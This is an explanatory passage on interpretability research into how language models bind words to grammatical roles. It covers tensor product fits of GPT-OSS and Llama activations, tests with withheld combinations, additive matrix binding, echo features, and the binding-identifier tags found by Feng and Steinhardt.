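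An edit that moves a word might only change its place in the row and not its grammatical role. To check this, the researchers compared edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognized the popular librarian."
- "The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognized the tutor behind the popular librarian."

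In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth position to eighth, but it moves to the object of the verb in one and away from the object in the other. If only a word's position in the sentence mattered, an edit found for one sentence should work equally well on the other.

For this pair of edits in the present-tense task, the matching edit worked every time and the swapped edit never did. The results were less clear for sentences with relative clauses ("the miner who the professor stops"). In the worst case, swapped edits worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 98 and 100 per cent for matching ones. GPT-OSS clearly tracks grammatical role in these tasks, but it may also use word order.

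### Combinations that the fit never included

All of this could still happen in a network that stores cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as unrelated features, because the equation can represent a lookup table. Suppose each letter's vector is zero except for a single 1 in its own position, and the same is true of each role's vector. Then each combination of letter and role puts a 1 in a different cell of the table of products, and W can assign any vector to each cell.

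A successful substitution doesn't by itself show that a network binds fillers to roles in a consistent way. McCoy and colleagues built a network whose encoder gave every combination of letter and position its own random vector, so it had no systematic way of binding them. They then trained a decoder to copy lists from the encoder's output. DISCOVER fitted this network well too.

Withholding some combinations during fitting distinguishes the two cases. The researchers fitted the equation to lists in which A never came first, B never came second, and so on, then used it to generate vectors for lists that broke these rules. The method failed completely on the network with random vectors but succeeded on a network they had built to use tensor products.

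The results for the trained networks were compared with a demanding baseline. If a list has three unfamiliar combinations, a decoder might recognise their letters and place all the others correctly, but have to guess where these three go. There are six ways to arrange them, so it would be right one time in six. With five unfamiliar combinations, it would be right one time in 120.

Nearly all the trained networks beat this baseline. For full stops at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8b, accuracy was 90 per cent on a set of examples with five unfamiliar combinations. But the researchers also used these examples to tune the fit, and the result depended on a penalty that pushes the fit to leave parts of the filler and role vectors unused. Without the penalty, accuracy was zero. The method is therefore sensitive to this penalty, but the positive result stands, because the penalty only discourages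 the fit from acting as a lookup table. It couldn't produce correct vectors for unfamiliar combinations if the network's own vectors had no consistent pattern.

GPT-OSS also did well on five of its six tasks, scoring between 94 and 100 per cent with two unfamiliar combinations. On the sixth, arithmetic, it scored 43 per cent, below the baseline of 50. Ten digits may have been too few examples for the fit to capture how digits and positions combine, or GPT-OSS may not represent numbers in this way. The second explanation is plausible because other models represent numbers as helices.

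The network had already been trained on the combinations in these tests, which were new only to the equation. Networks often do badly with new combinations. In one experiment by Kim and Linzen, networks whose training data used "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop consistent vectors only for the combinations in its training data. If so, someone who has found the format can't assume that the network will apply it to a new kind of sentence.

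### Formats that the test can't tell apart

The two-sided scheme can reproduce either one-sided scheme. If a network recorded only each letter's place from the right, the fit could use the same vector for every two-sided role with that place from the right, whatever its place from the left. So the 99.98 per cent accuracy doesn't show that the list-reversing network records places from the left. Testing that would require simplifying the scheme until the accuracy dropped. McCoy and colleagues didn't try this, because they wanted to know whether any tensor product fits, not which one is simplest.

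McCoy and colleagues also supplied the roles themselves. An earlier version of the method learned the roles from the data, but they preferred tasks where they could guess the roles with confidence. Like Shannon's codebreaker with a list of possible cipher types, they can't tell from a poor fit what the right scheme would be. The method also doesn't explain how a network produces its vectors. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

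There is also a mathematical ambiguity. Once we fix the role, binding a word to it and multiplying by W amounts to a single linear transformation of the word's vector. We could therefore drop the tensor product and write

activation vector = A × cats + B × dogs + b,

where the table of weights A marks a word as the subject and B marks it as the object. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, a survey of proposed solutions to the binding problem, discuss this scheme under the name of additive matrix binding. They point out that it resembles what attention does, since an attention head multiplies the vectors of other tokens by a table of weights and adds the result to the current one. The resemblance isn't exact, because real networks also apply nonlinear steps and each head can pass on only part of a vector. Even so, it seems a more natural description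 of how a transformer could build such vectors than multiplying fillers by roles, which McCoy and colleagues don't claim networks do.

Other proposals compress the table of products or replace it with a different operation. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major ones are special cases of their equation, so DISCOVER would fit a network that used any of them but couldn't identify which one. This doesn't trouble them, because their main claim is that the network combines each filler with a role by multiplication and adds up the results, which is true of all these schemes.

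The tensor product is more restrictive than a separate table of weights for each role when there are many roles and the role vectors are short. When GPT-OSS put sentences into the passive, the winning scheme had 1,130 roles but role vectors of only 50 numbers, so every role's table of weights had to be a mixture of the same 50 tables. The fit would probably have failed if the roles had nothing in common. The experiments with letters had 21 roles and role vectors of 20 numbers, so the fit barely tested whether the roles had anything in common.

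The Othello network offers similar evidence of shared structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports that the fitted weights reflect the layout of the board, and that one can calculate the separate linear probe for each square directly from these weights. Zhang and McCoy likewise used unbinding to derive probes for words and numbers from their fitted equation, without training the probes on labels, and these performed about as well as ordinary probes. Ordinary probes should therefore succeed if the format is a tensor product, but their success doesn't favor a tensor product over the other schemes.

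If networks do bind in one of these ways, a list of features from a sparse autoencoder will be longer than necessary. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, so that the vector becomes x + Ay. A feature then appears as v when it belongs to the current token and as Av when it belongs to the previous one. An autoencoder would list the two directions as unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" features. They suggest that echoes could also make steering unreliable, because someone who finds Av with a probe and subtracts it leaves v untouched. They proposed testing this conjecture by looking for a single transformation that pairs up many apparently duplicate features.

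### Matching tags on separate tokens

A transformer can also solve part of the binding problem without packing a whole structure into one vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied texts that describe, for example, a green square and a blue circle. They concluded that the model attaches a matching tag, called a binding identifier, to the vectors of words that belong together, so "green" and "square" share one tag and "blue" and "circle" share another. A later layer can then find the circle's colour by matching tags. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by intervening on the vectors and found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

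Such a tag can simply be added to a word's vector, as long as each word stays at its own token. If we add up all four vectors, we get

green + square + blue + circle + 2 × tag 1 + 2 × tag 2,

which is also the sum for a blue square and a green circle. Tags therefore work between tokens, but a single vector that holds the whole description needs something like multiplication. This means that the two accounts needn't compete. A model could use tags to look up which colour goes with which shape and still collect a bound summary of the sentence at the full stop.

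McCoy and colleagues' results on GPT-OSS don't rule out either account. The model did better with vectors that each held several words than with vectors that held one, which simple tags don't explain. But the edits also showed that a word's identity is stored mainly at its own token, as we would expect if the model used tags. The tasks also differed, since Feng and Steinhardt studied how a model connects facts stated in a text, while in most of McCoy and colleagues' tasks the model had to transform a sentence, a list or a sum.

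Wattenberg and Viégas describe other ways of storing a relation across tokens. A vector might hold the position of another token, like a pointer in a computer program, and at least one study has found attention heads that seem to use positions this way. A relation can also be stored in the distance between two words' vectors, with no single vector representing it. In BERT, a language model from 2018, researchers found a fixed linear transformation after which the squared distance between two words roughly equals the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Squared distance can match the number of steps because each step can be a move of length 1 in a new perpendicular direction, so two words that are two steps apart have a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2.

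Tags would be hard to find with most of the usual methods. As Wattenberg and Viégas explain, tags only need to be far enough apart to tell one from another, and the tag that marks the green square in one text could mark something unrelated in the next. An autoencoder or a probe looks for directions that keep the same meaning across texts, so it might find nothing. Feng and Steinhardt did find some regularity in the tags, which form a continuous space where nearby tags are harder for the model to distinguish.

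In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models texts in which, for example, Box Z holds coffee, Box M holds a stone and Box H holds a map. A small part of the activation space mainly encoded the order in which the boxes and their contents appeared, and changing the vectors there changed which items the model bound together. On this account, the tag shared by "Box M" and "stone" means roughly "second". The tag would then have a stable meaning across texts, and a researcher who knows the order of the items could look for it with labelled examples.
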